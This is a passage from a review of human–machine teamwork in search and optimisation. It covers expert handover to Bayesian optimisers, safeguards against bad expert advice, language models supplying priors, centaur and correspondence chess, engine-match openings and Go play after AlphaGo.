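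The researchers then combined the two by giving each optimiser the expert's results up to one of five points, labelled A to E, and a narrower range of settings that the expert had chosen. The expert had no further say. After the earliest handover, at A, each optimiser beat the expert in between 20% and 43% of its games. All three did best after a handover at C, where the best of them had a median cost of $52,000, about half the expert's. After handovers at D and E, the cost rose again. In a presentation of these results, Lam Research, which ran the study, contrasts a handover after which optimisers beat the expert in 42% of games with one after which they did so in 99%.

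The total cost therefore forms a V when plotted against the amount of expert data. It combines the expert's spending before the handover with the optimiser's spending afterwards, so a later handover lowers the total only if it saves the optimiser more than the expert spends on the extra data. Suppose the expert could spend $20,000, $40,000 or $60,000, after which the optimiser would need $90,000, $15,000 or $10,000. The totals are $110,000, $55,000 and $70,000, with the rise at the end occurring because the expert's last $20,000 saves the optimiser only $5,000.

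The expert's data became less useful because the engineers' method suited only the first part of the task. In 95% of their choices they changed only one or two controls, which makes it easy to see what each control does, and their early progress was fast. Progress slowed near the target, where they had to meet all six requirements at once. Changing one control to fix one measurement can spoil another, so the final adjustments probably require changing several controls together, as the optimisers routinely did.

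A laboratory copying this approach would need to know when to hand over. Kanarik and colleagues found the best handover point by playing 100 games from each possible point, which would be too expensive with real wafers. They also tried other engineers' data and found that the savings depended on the pairing of engineer and algorithm. They think looser targets might remove the right-hand side of the V, and that side might dominate when an existing process only needs retuning.

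### The expert's data and the expert's range

The optimisers received two kinds of help at once, and the narrower range was worth a lot by itself. In the full range, about 0.003% of random recipes met the target. In the expert's range, 0.27% did, which is 90 times as many. (The ratio is rough, because these rates amount to about one success in 35,000 random recipes and seven in 2,700.)

At $2,000 per recipe, the expert's budget covers 52 recipes. Random choices within the expert's range would therefore beat the expert in 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^52, or 13%, of games, which matches Kanarik and colleagues' estimate. The best optimiser managed 11% in the full range, so narrowing the range helped about as much as using a good search method.

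The range does not account for the whole gain. The researchers describe a single narrowed range, so the improvement between handovers at A and C presumably came from the additional data. They also ran handovers without the range, and concluded that the optimisers became competent only once they had relevant data, and "preferably" the range as well. Starting an optimiser from random recipes inside the expert's range could separate the two effects more fully.

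Neither contribution made the search more diverse, because the range ruled out most of the space and the data followed one engineer's path towards the target. The optimisers did most of the exploring, and their choices often looked "sacrificial" to people used to steady progress. Kanarik and colleagues warn that engineers will have to resist intervening when they see such choices.

### Advice without experiments

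The expert in Kanarik and colleagues' study passed on knowledge partly by running experiments. Asking experts what they believe can be much cheaper, and researchers have tried several forms of such advice.

One is a prior, which the method in *HapBO* expresses as a function π that gives each setting x a value between 0 and 1. The optimiser computes its usual score for each setting and multiplies it by

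M(x) = (1 − α) + απ(x),

where α is the level of trust in the expert. At α = 0.6, a setting that the expert considers ideal keeps its full score, and one that the expert considers hopeless keeps 40% of it. The optimiser will still try the "hopeless" setting if its usual score is more than 2.5 times as high. The method caps α at 0.9, so no setting loses more than 90% of its score.

Huang, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge*, ask experts which of two settings is better, because people often find it easier to compare two options than to put a number on one. A neural network learns the shape of the expert's beliefs from the answers, and shares most of its internal structure with the model that the optimiser fits to the experiments. At first, the training gives equal weight to the expert's answers and the experimental results.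 After 50 experiments, the expert's answers get about 7% of the weight.

A third approach lets the expert choose from a varied shortlist. In Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, the optimiser finds the setting with the highest score, then adds alternatives that also score well but lie far apart. It measures how far apart they lie by the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the settings, which is zero if two settings are identical. The expert sees the whole list with predicted results and picks one setting to test. Always picking the top-scoring setting would be ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

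In this last method, the program generates varied options and the person chooses among them. In *BO-Muse* (2023), each batch of experiments contains one setting chosen by the expert and one chosen by the optimiser. The researchers make the optimiser explore more than usual to compensate for the expert, who they assume will explore too little.

### Protection against bad advice

An expert can be confident and wrong, so most of these methods limit the damage. Some reduce the expert's influence on a fixed schedule, regardless of the experimental results. Others reduce it as results contradict the expert, or test the expert's beliefs and discard those that fail. *HapBO* instead relies on the lower limit on M(x).

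Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, prove what they call a no-harm guarantee. Their expert accepts or rejects proposed settings, and a model learns to predict these answers. At each step the program computes two candidates, one that ignores the expert and one that takes the expert's beliefs into account. It considers the second only if two conditions hold:

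- On an optimistic estimate, the candidate could be at least as good as the best setting is on a pessimistic one.
- The program's uncertainty about the ordinary candidate is no more than η times its uncertainty about this one. The default value of η is 3.

The first condition rejects advice that the data already rule out. The second stops the expert from keeping the search in well-explored regions while others remain highly uncertain. If either condition fails, the program tests the ordinary candidate. If both hold and the program can't predict the expert's answer, it asks the expert.

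The guarantee covers regret, the total amount by which the trials fall short of the best possible result. With high probability, regret after T trials grows no faster than γ√T, where γ measures how much T trials could reveal about the problem. This limit does not depend on the expert's beliefs, so it holds even if the expert is trying to mislead the program. Xu and colleagues also show that the program needs the expert less often as the search goes on.

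The proof requires a bounded range of settings, well-behaved measurement errors, and an objective that is smooth in the sense the optimiser's model requires. The expert's answers may contain random slips, but the beliefs behind them must also be smooth and must not change during the search. That last condition is doubtful for a scientist who learns from the results, though Xu and colleagues found that making the model forget old answers made little difference.

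The "no harm" guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it limits how fast regret grows, not how large it gets in a particular search. Misleading advice raises the limit to (2 + η)/4 times its value without advice, or 1.25 times at the default setting. Even with this guarantee, a laboratory that can run only 20 trials might lose several of them to bad advice.

Later guarantees have similar limits. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* reduces the expert's influence by a factor that grows with the square of the number of trials, so it guarantees only that the search does at least as well as ordinary optimisation in the long run. *HapBO* proves that, without measurement noise, its prior worsens the guaranteed rate of progress by a factor of at most 1/(1 − α(1 − π\*)), where π\* is the prior's value at the true best setting. This bound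 is 1 if π\* is 1, however wrong the prior is about everything else, but 10 if π\* is 0 and α is 0.9.

None of these results guarantees that good advice will help. Xu and colleagues argue that a method may be unable to guarantee both a speed-up and protection from bad advice, because the first guarantee requires assuming that the expert is right.

### Experts of varying accuracy

Researchers often test these methods with simulated experts, whose accuracy they can control. The table compares each method with the same kind of search without advice.

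| Test | Form of advice | Useless or hostile advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Comparing two settings | Random answers made results worse | Faster early progress |
| Xu and colleagues | Accepting or rejecting | About the same, even with hostile answers | Faster |
| Savage and del Rio Chanona | Choosing from a shortlist | Random choices were worse without noise, but matched or beat ordinary optimisation with it | Faster |
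| *HapBO* | A prior | A hostile prior did harm at first, then the search largely recovered | Lower final error |

The experts did not need to be very accurate. In Huang and colleagues' tests, experts who answered at least 60% of the comparisons correctly had done no harm by the end of the search. At 80% accuracy, the search was between 1 and 25 times as fast, depending on the problem. *HapBO* used descriptions of functions only loosely related to the real one, and found some benefit even at a correlation of about 0.1.

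Savage and del Rio Chanona tested a chooser that picked settings at random, which is close to the matched-noise control that most studies of human input lack. In problems with two variables and no measurement noise, an expert had to pick the best setting on the list about 75% of the time to beat ordinary optimisation. When measurement noise was 5% of the function's range, choosing at random did as well as ordinary optimisation, and at 10% it did better. Random choices also matched or beat ordinary optimisation in problems with two, five and ten variables and 2.5% noise. The researchers attribute this to the extra exploration.

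Simulated experts who chose better than chance still did better than those who chose at random. But the gap between a perfect expert and ordinary optimisation shrank as the number of variables grew. The researchers plotted only average results for the noise tests, so it is hard to say how reliable the smaller differences are.

Researchers choose the errors that simulated experts make, and real experts may make different ones. Huang and colleagues also tested eight students, who looked at a plot of each function for two minutes and then answered 25 questions from memory. Their answers were right between 52% and 88% of the time and sped up the search. This shows that the method can use imperfect human knowledge, but not that experts have such knowledge about a new problem, because the students had already seen each function.

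Xu and colleagues' test with four battery researchers is more informative on that point. The researchers, who had postdoctoral-level knowledge, judged mixtures for the electrolyte, the substance that carries charge inside a lithium-ion battery. Two of the four tasks used familiar materials and two used new kinds of material. For each task, the experts accepted or rejected 50 random mixtures, and a model of their answers then helped guide the optimiser. The experts also chose mixtures to test without any help.

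On the familiar materials, the experts' advice sped up the search, and on one of those tasks the experts working alone beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation. On the new materials, the same experts working alone did worse than random choice. Methods that relied heavily on their advice made slow progress there, while Xu and colleagues' method ended up level with ordinary optimisation. The experts' judgement was least reliable on the new materials, where a laboratory might most want someone to suggest unfamiliar directions.

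Experts took between a few seconds and several minutes to give each judgement, while making and testing a prototype battery cell takes at least a week.

### Chemists choosing from an algorithm's list

In *Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*, Duros, Grizou and colleagues (2019) had chemists and an algorithm work together to learn which conditions produce crystals of a very large molecule containing 120 molybdenum atoms. In each of ten rounds, the algorithm proposed 20 experiments, a chemist picked ten, and a robot carried them out. In other runs, the algorithm or a chemist chose all 100 experiments alone.

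The researchers then trained a model on each set of results and tested how well it predicted the outcomes of 989 experiments. Before the new experiments, its accuracy was 66.5%.

| Who chose the experiments | Runs | Accuracy after 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist and algorithm | 3 | 75.6% |
| Algorithm | 2 | 71.8% |
| Chemist | 2 | 66.3% |

The teams' synergy was 3.8 percentage points, or about 38 more correct predictions. The chemists working alone added nothing measurable, but their choices appeared to improve the algorithm's list. As selectors, they chose only among the algorithm's experiments, so they could not propose a poor one of their own.

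The joint teams also found crystals across a wider range of conditions. The conditions that produced crystals spanned a volume of 0.0212 in the researchers' units for the joint teams, compared with 0.0156 for the algorithm. This measure counts only successful experiments, so it is closer to useful diversity than a measure of all the conditions tried. Random search does badly on a related measure, probably because it finds few crystals.

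It is less clear how the chemists achieved this. Each tended to move the search in a consistent direction, two towards larger amounts of one ingredient and the third towards more acid. Moving steadily in one direction could take the search beyond the region where the first crystals had formed, so a narrow preference at each step could widen the search overall.

Savage and del Rio Chanona's results suggest that random picks might also have produced some of the gain. The researchers changed the algorithm to propose 20 experiments per round so that the chemists could choose ten, but they did not test having a computer choose ten at random. Chance variation between runs may have contributed too, since there were three team runs and two of each other kind, and the accuracy of the team runs varied by about two percentage points.

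The chemists' poor results when working alone may not be typical either. In the group's earlier study, *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates*, the algorithm reached 82.4%, the chemists 77.1% and random search 68.1%. Those chemists chose more informative experiments than random search did, unlike those in Jia and colleagues' study. The two chemists followed noticeably different strategies, so results from so few people depend heavily on who takes part.

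### Steering a scheduler

Programs that plan routes and timetables also get stuck in local optima, and people can try to help them escape. In *Human-Guided Simple Search* (2000), Anderson and colleagues used a deliberately simple program to improve a set of delivery routes until it reached a local optimum. A person watching the routes on a display then picked a promising area for it to work on next, or moved it away from a poor solution. On standard test problems, the results were competitive with those of most earlier automatic systems.

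This is one of the few cases where the person's job was explicitly to get a search unstuck. But the researchers had made the program simple on purpose, and the person was compensating for that. More elaborate programs can leave a local optimum without help, for example by temporarily accepting a worse route or restarting from a random one.

Real-time control leaves less room for human judgement. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (2010), Cummings, Clare and Hart had operators supervise a simulated group of uncrewed vehicles while a planner prompted them to consider new schedules at one of three rates. Frequent prompts could overload the operators and make the whole system perform worse, which shows that people's limited attention becomes a bigger problem as the search gets faster. Operators who did not go along with the prompts also tended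 to do worse, but this might be because less capable operators both ignore prompts and perform badly. The experiment compared rates of prompting, so it does not show how the planner would have done alone.

### Language models as substitute experts

If an expert mostly contributes background knowledge, a language model might be able to provide it instead. Kanarik and colleagues' optimisers started without any, so their defeat shows that this knowledge helps, but not that it has to come from a person.

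*HapBO* tested this on 40 problems of tuning machine-learning programs. A language model read a description of each task, with identifying details removed, and wrote the prior. The average final error was 0.0026 above the best possible, compared with 0.0092 for the same optimiser without a prior. The language model used about 15,000 tokens per problem to write the prior.

The researchers also considered whether the model had memorised the answers to these public problems. It could not produce the best settings, although its blind guesses achieved 48% to 68% of the possible improvement. The method also did best on a new problem that the researchers built, whose answers could not have been in the training data.

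The result was different for a task in neuroscience. The aim was to find which electrode on a rat's motor cortex produces the strongest response in a given leg muscle. The researchers tried three sources for the prior:

- With the language model alone, the search did no better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation.
- With the language model and the expert's one-sentence hint, the search needed less than half as many trials to match ordinary optimisation's final result.
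- With data from the experts' earlier experiments, it also needed less than half.

The electrodes the model guessed blind on this task were worse than average, so it evidently had little information about the layout of this array. One sentence from an expert who knew the layout was enough to compensate. As in the etching game, the expert helped by saying where good settings were likely to be.

The contrast fits a 2024 suggestion by Xu and colleagues that language models might eventually replace experts in areas where people share plenty of data in papers and on websites, such as tuning machine-learning programs. Knowledge that exists mainly in one laboratory is harder to replace. A more capable model would not necessarily solve this, since stronger models gave *HapBO* more accurate priors but improved the search only modestly.

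Other recent methods consult a language model throughout the search. In *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the model's changing preferences steer the optimiser at every step. In *HapBO*'s tests, this method had an average final error of 0.0053, which was lower than with no advice but higher than with a single prior written at the start. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) puts a language model in charge of the whole loop and leaves the statistical modelling to a conventional optimiser. The language model then replaces both the adviser and the scientist who decides what to try.

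A language model can also answer questions meant for an expert, using knowledge that someone else supplies. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies this to a battery design problem. For each pair of situations, the model judges where a low-fidelity simulation needs the larger upward correction. It answered 24 of these questions in about five minutes. The model is instructed to rely on background knowledge supplied with the problem, and to declare a tie if that knowledge does not settle the matter. This saves an expert the tedium of making the comparisons, but someone still has to write down what is known about the battery.

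## Tournament records from chess played with engines

Chess players have competed with the help of engines since 1998, so chess has a longer record of human–machine teamwork than any of the experiments so far. The record is also messier, because teams chose their own computers and nobody assigned players at random to work with or without an engine. But some tournaments let engines enter alone, which provides a baseline that many studies of teamwork lack.

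### From León to freestyle

In June 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. Each player had an hour per game and could consult the engine Fritz 5. The match ended 3–3. Because both players had an engine, the result could not show whether either played better than an engine would have alone. The later León events, up to 2002, had the same limitation.

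Freestyle chess dropped the restrictions, so an entrant could be a person, an engine or any combination of people and engines, on any hardware. A team in which a person makes the final choice of move is called a centaur. Between 2005 and 2008, the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight freestyle tournaments on an internet chess server.

Early results favoured centaurs. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists in the first event were titled players working with computers. Two versions of Hydra, a machine with special chess hardware and 16 or 32 processors, did not reach the quarter-finals. The only quarter-finalist playing without human help lost to a grandmaster with a weaker computer. In one of their games, the grandmaster left the machine with a bishop stuck behind its own pawns, a weakness that took more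 than 20 moves to affect the game.

Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398), won the Freestyle Chess Tournament using three ordinary computers. They beat a team led by the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov by 2.5 to 1.5 in the final, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). One win and three draws could easily be luck, but the pair had also finished a point ahead of everyone else in both earlier stages. They were probably very good at using engines, despite being weak players by tournament standards.

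### How centaurs used their engines

Cramton and Stephen explained in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005) that they did much of their work before the game. Stephen had tried out one opening in hundreds of online games between engines, and the pair followed this preparation for 17 moves in the decisive game against Dobrov. The preparation included a pawn advance that Stephen had found in a correspondence game. Opening books listed the position as satisfactory for Black because White usually retreated a bishop instead.

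Once their prepared moves ran out, they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from experience or because the engines agreed on them. They divided the lines between themselves and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. They sometimes overruled both. On move 23 against Dobrov, they rejected the first choice of almost every engine and played a queen move that hindered Dobrov's only sensible plan. They did worst in very complicated positions, where they ran short of time.

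Dagh Nielsen, a mathematician rated 2163 who won the fifth event in 2007, relied on one engine, Rybka, and on knowing its faults. One computer followed Rybka's best line as deeply as possible while another showed the top few alternatives, so Nielsen could see whether a move was forced. Rybka was poor at judging distant endings with only kings and pawns. In a game that looked drawn, Nielsen therefore searched for a way into such an ending and found a rook check that won.

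These players widened the search in the opening by adding moves that books and engines had passed over. Later they mostly narrowed it by telling the engines which few moves to examine. The economist Tyler Cowen lists similar contributions in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013): a person can cut off unpromising lines, look harder at positions where engines disagree, save time on obvious moves, and set traps for an opponent whose opening moves are predictable.

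Some of these advantages depend on the opponent. In the fifth final, Nielsen gave up a rook for a bishop in a line prepared months earlier. The opposing team spent 20 minutes on one reply and eventually lost. The sacrifice worked partly because it surprised them. Months of preparation also allow far more computing than an opponent can do during a game, so a fair baseline would give an engine the same computing time to prepare.

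### Engines that entered alone

The sixth event, in June 2007, comes closest to a direct comparison. Nickel (2007) reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about half of the 112 entrants let their engines play automatically. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engine-only, including the leader, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors. None of the grandmasters qualified.

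If people had added much, centaurs should have taken more than half of the places. The comparison is rough, because hardware varied widely and one of the five centaur qualifiers had time to play only two games as a centaur. Engine-only entries also involved some human work. For example, the leader's operator credited its improvement since the previous event partly to better opening preparation.

The centaurs did better in the final. Nickel (2007) reports in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Vasik Rajlich, the programmer of Rybka, won it together with Iweta Rajlich, and that the 32-processor machine came sixth. Few people could have known an engine's weaknesses as well as its programmer did. But a ten-player final has too few games to show that centaurs were better in general. Nickel also reports that a year earlier, an engine-only player tied for first with Rajlich's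 team in the main stage of the third event.

After the sixth event, the organisers considered allowing 90 minutes per player instead of 60. Many players wanted slower games because they expected people to contribute more in them.

### Regan's comparison of 850 performances

Match results depend on luck and on the opposition, so another approach is to judge the moves themselves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), the computer chess expert Kenneth Regan used the engine Stockfish 4 to analyse 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments and 849 by computers alone in the same years. If the two groups had played equally well, each would have taken about half of the top places.

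Freestyle accounted for 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100 in the ranking by agreement with Stockfish's choice of move. It accounted for slightly less than half in the ranking by average error, which is how many pawns worse the moves were than Stockfish's choice, by Stockfish's own evaluation. The outcome was the same when Regan gave less weight to errors in lopsided positions.

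The two measures can rank players differently because agreement doesn't measure how much worse a different move is. Suppose one player matches Stockfish on seven moves out of ten and loses 0.2 pawns on each of the others, for an average error of 0.06. A second player who matches it on only five but loses 0.04 pawns on each of the rest has a lower average error, 0.02, despite agreeing with Stockfish less often.

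Comparing engines can also raise a team's agreement with the judge engine without improving its play. Suppose two moves are equally good, and every engine, including the judge, independently picks the first with 70% probability. A single engine matches the judge 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A team that follows the majority of three engines picks the first move 78% of the time and matches the judge 61% of the time. Cramton and Stephen chose some of their candidate moves by consensus, so this effect could explain part of freestyle's lead.

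The choice of baseline also affected the error results. About half of the computer performances came from CEGT, a series of engine matches, and Regan found that these dominated the rankings on error. CEGT gave each engine two hours for its first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. Freestyle may have done worse on error because its players had less time.

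The engine used to judge the moves can bias the results in two ways. Regan's earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, which could have favoured the many freestyle teams that played with earlier versions of Rybka. Stockfish 4 avoids that problem, since only an ancestor of it existed at the time of the tournaments, but it rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players could. Regan argues that such brief analysis can still measure the overall quality of play. However, it may count a deep, correct idea as an error, and a centaur would deserve the most credit for moves of that kind.

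The freestyle group also included all the engines that had entered alone. The study therefore compares freestyle tournaments with computer tournaments, and we cannot tell from its results how much better the centaurs' moves were than those of engine-only entrants in the same tournaments.

### Which people do well with engines

In the data from *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023), ordinary chess skill was a poor guide to success with engines. The study followed 112 rated players who had entered centaur or engine tournaments by 2017, and tracked their results in ordinary tournaments too. In what the paper calls engine chess, the engine plays by itself, but a person selects it, adjusts its settings and prepares its openings.

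| | Ordinary chess | Centaur chess | Engine chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games drawn | 39% | 54% | 77% |
| Average length, in moves by each side | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| Games in the main analysis | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Did a higher ordinary rating predict more wins? | Yes | No | No |

In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur chess, a higher player rating had no detectable effect on winning and only slightly reduced the risk of losing. The engine's rating did not predict results either, probably because anyone could get a top engine free or cheaply.

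Players whose record in earlier centaur events was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. Krakowski and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a separate skill at working with machines. They traced the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their sample, and ten of those had studied computing or data science. Only six had an official chess rating, and those ratings averaged 1,994.

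Better hardware could produce the same pattern. The analysis accounts for each engine's strength but not for the computer it ran on, so a player who always had a powerful machine would look skilled.

Krakowski and colleagues also describe the skill of working with machines as possibly "negatively related" to ordinary chess skill. This rests on 84 games of engine chess and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.063). The method compares players with themselves at other times, so it tests whether their records in engine chess declined as their ordinary ratings rose. It cannot show that grandmasters do worse than amateurs. The evidence that ordinary skill hardly mattered in centaur chess is stronger, and it holds for 2005 to 2008, before most of the strong players had left.

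None of this shows synergy, since centaurs and engines in the study mostly played in separate tournaments. A skilled centaur could beat other centaurs regularly and still be no better than an engine alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi grouped chess research from 2023 to 2026 into 84 families of studies and found that only seven evaluated human–AI synergy.

### When engines alone caught up

The date when people stopped being able to improve on chess engines depends on how much time the players have. Cowen wrote in November 2013 that people had long been unable to help in games lasting a minute or less. Cowen judged that the best centaurs (teams of a human and an engine) were still ahead of engines alone around 2008 in games with 90 minutes per game. By 2013, some experienced players thought that this lead had ended, but that people still helped when they had a day per move. Cowen suggested that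 with less time, human attempts to improve on the engine "may simply amount to noise".

In 2017, an engine called Zor won a freestyle tournament with a $20,000 prize fund, and the best centaur came third. So engines probably caught up with centaurs at tournament speeds between 2008 and 2017, perhaps by about 2013. A more precise date would require matches between centaurs and engines on identical hardware. Kasparov still maintained in 2017 that a centaur with the right operator could beat the best engines.

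The selector formula predicts that human help will fade as engines improve, just as Maia's help faded when Leela became much stronger. Cowen adds that choosing between engines becomes harder, because their differences shrink as they all approach perfect play. In earlier years a person might know that one engine misunderstood blocked positions and another was better in endgames.

### Correspondence chess and the ceiling of draws

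Almost all games in correspondence chess now end in draws. Players have days to think about each move, and the international federation allows them to use engines, so if people can still contribute anywhere in competitive chess, it should be here.

Hans Berliner won the fifth world correspondence chess championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd, which ran from 2020 to 2022, with two wins and no losses. One win came from what Edwards, in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), calls a clerical error, and the other came because his opponent withdrew. He drew all his other games. Three players had shared the previous title, and ten shared the title in the next championship, which finished in 2025. Edwards reports that strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

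Edwards nevertheless gives examples of ideas that people added before engines used neural networks. In one game, a published guide recommended castling, and engines of the time favoured it because it led to an ending with an extra pawn, but the opponent could have drawn that ending. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a winning ending that was too many moves ahead for the engines to find. In a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards won with a new twelfth move that seemed to lose a piece unless an engine searched deeply.

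The most ambitious example comes from the 32nd final. Edwards wanted to make Sergey Osipov advance a pawn, square by square, until White could attack on the other side of the board. Forcing the first step took 37 moves of manoeuvring. Edwards believed that the next step was possible too, but that it would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have let Osipov claim a draw. Edwards tried another plan, and the game was drawn after 119 moves.

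Other followers think that computing power and diligence explain the results. Edwards's own account partly supports this view, since he attributes the earlier wins to "out-researching" opponents. The opening ideas came from long preparation with engines. The plan against Osipov, however original, produced the same result as nearly every other game, and a plan is not better just because an engine would not have found it.

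People may still contribute something despite the draws. Suppose a player's ideas turn 2% of drawn games into wins and never cause a loss. Over 16 games, this player has only a 28% chance of winning even once (1 − 0.98^16). In nearly three out of four such events, the player would score the same as someone who always copies the engine. If both sides already play well enough to draw, better moves may never affect the score.

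A direct test would give Edwards's computers and thinking time to a novice who always played the engine's first choice. If the novice drew as often against the same opponents, that would suggest Edwards's judgement no longer affected results. But the test would need very many games or starting positions that are harder to draw.

### Choosing openings for engine matches

Tournaments between engines use starting positions that favor one side, and a person usually selects them. In the final of the 27th season of TCEC, a leading engine competition, Stockfish played Leela from openings chosen by Jeroen Noomen. The engines played each opening twice, swapping sides, so neither benefited overall from having the better position. According to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025), 47% of the games were draws.

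An opening has to be unbalanced by the right amount to show a clear difference between two engines. Suppose Black never wins, the stronger engine wins a share a of its games with White, and the weaker engine wins a share b. Over each pair of games with colors swapped, the stronger engine outscores the weaker by an average of a − b points. In a balanced opening, these shares might be 4% and 2%, a lead of 0.02 points. In an opening that is hopeless for Black, they might be 98% and 96%, which gives the same lead. In an opening on the border between a draw and a win, they might be 60% and 40%, a lead of 0.2 points, which is ten times as large for the same two engines.

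The openings also supply variety that the engines might not produce by themselves. In 60% of the pairs, the two games stayed identical for more than one move after the prescribed opening, even though Stockfish and Leela had swapped sides. In one pair, the games stayed identical for 21 turns. Two engines with different designs often chose the same move, much as different language models often give the same answer.

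Noomen's choice of openings widened the range of positions without determining how either engine played them. This made the match more informative, which is a different benefit from stronger moves. In Krakowski and colleagues' data, 77% of engine games were drawn, which suggests how much the openings might help, but other engines played those games in earlier years. A program could also generate random openings and keep those that an engine rates as close to winning. Comparing Noomen's openings with such a set would show whether human judgement still matters in choosing them.

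## Go records before and after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. For years, the best programs were far weaker than professionals. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and in 2017 programs stronger than any professional became freely available. Professional game records go back centuries, so researchers can compare human play before and after AlphaGo.

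Those comparisons show how programs changed people. Evidence that people diversify a program's search has to come instead from how programs have used human games and positions.

### Better moves and earlier departures

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021, from the first 60 moves of each game. It rated the moves using KataGo, a free program that plays Go far better than people. In each position, KataGo chose its own move, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the human one. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move wins 54% of the time and the player's wins 51%, the player scores 97.

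The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence that no earlier game in the database contained, then subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that departs from the record at move 10 scores 50, and later departures score lower. These scores tend to fall over time because the record keeps growing.

The quality of players' moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. Novelty also rose sharply, meaning that players left known sequences earlier. Shin and colleagues then compared the first move outside known sequences in each game with all other moves, controlling for the player and the move number. The table gives average move quality in percentage points, relative to the other moves played before superhuman AI.

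| Period | Departing moves | Other moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman AI | −0.61 | 0 |
| After | +0.50 | +0.60 |

Players used to lose about 0.6 points by leaving the record, and now lose about 0.1. The moves that left the record were still slightly worse than other moves, so when Shin and colleagues write that novel moves "became associated with higher decision quality", this is true only in comparison with earlier novel moves. The other moves include everything played after the departure, and since 99% of games have left the record by move 21, most of them were also made in unfamiliar positions.

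The final version of *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) covers 749,190 moves from 24,973 games played between 2015 and 2019. Before February 2017, when the program Leela became publicly available, professionals' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the program's best move. Afterwards the gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%. The improvement was greatest early in the game. Players of all skill levels improved, but younger and less skilled professionals improved most.

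Much of the gain came from avoiding large mistakes. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), an earlier draft covering 750,990 moves, reports that the worst mistake in each game shrank by 4 to 7 points. Professionals are not allowed to consult programs during a match, so they must have learned to play better without help.

### How much of it was copying

Both studies compare one period with another, so something else that changed around 2017 could explain part of the improvement. A natural experiment in South Korea makes this less likely. According to *Computers and chess masters*, Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

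*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) divides 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals into three periods: before AlphaGo's victory, between that victory and the release of open-source programs in October 2017, and after the release. The players learned from AI once they could examine a program's reasoning, so seeing its moves alone may not have been enough.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but quality also rose after 2016 among the other 60%. It rose too in moves 21 to 50, where nearly every position is new, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. They also added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the record, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that human moves repeating those sequences would no longer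 count as novel. The jump in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but players could still have borrowed from programs. A player could copy KataGo's second choice, or a move that another program prefers. If each added game ran to 60 moves, the 600,000 moves came from only about 10,000 games, which may cover little of what professionals see in years of study with programs. A player could also learn a general idea from a program, such as invading a corner early, and apply it in positions the program never showed, so many different new moves could come from the same few ideas.

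Other records suggest that players did imitate programs, especially in the opening. *PGD* (2022), which introduces a large database of professional games, reports that players' agreement with AI's preferred moves rose steeply after 2016 in the first 50 moves and much less later in the game. But not all of this agreement is due to AI. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of human games using a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor. The program's choices began to match the players' moves more often long before players could consult such a program, although agreement grew much faster from 2017.

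### New moves but fewer patterns

A standard corner pattern in Go is called a joseki. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, and tracks 80,952 of them across 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before 2017, the four most popular patterns made up between 8% and 13% of play each year. Soon afterwards, the top four made up as much as 37%. One pattern that players had almost never used rose to 18.7% of play.

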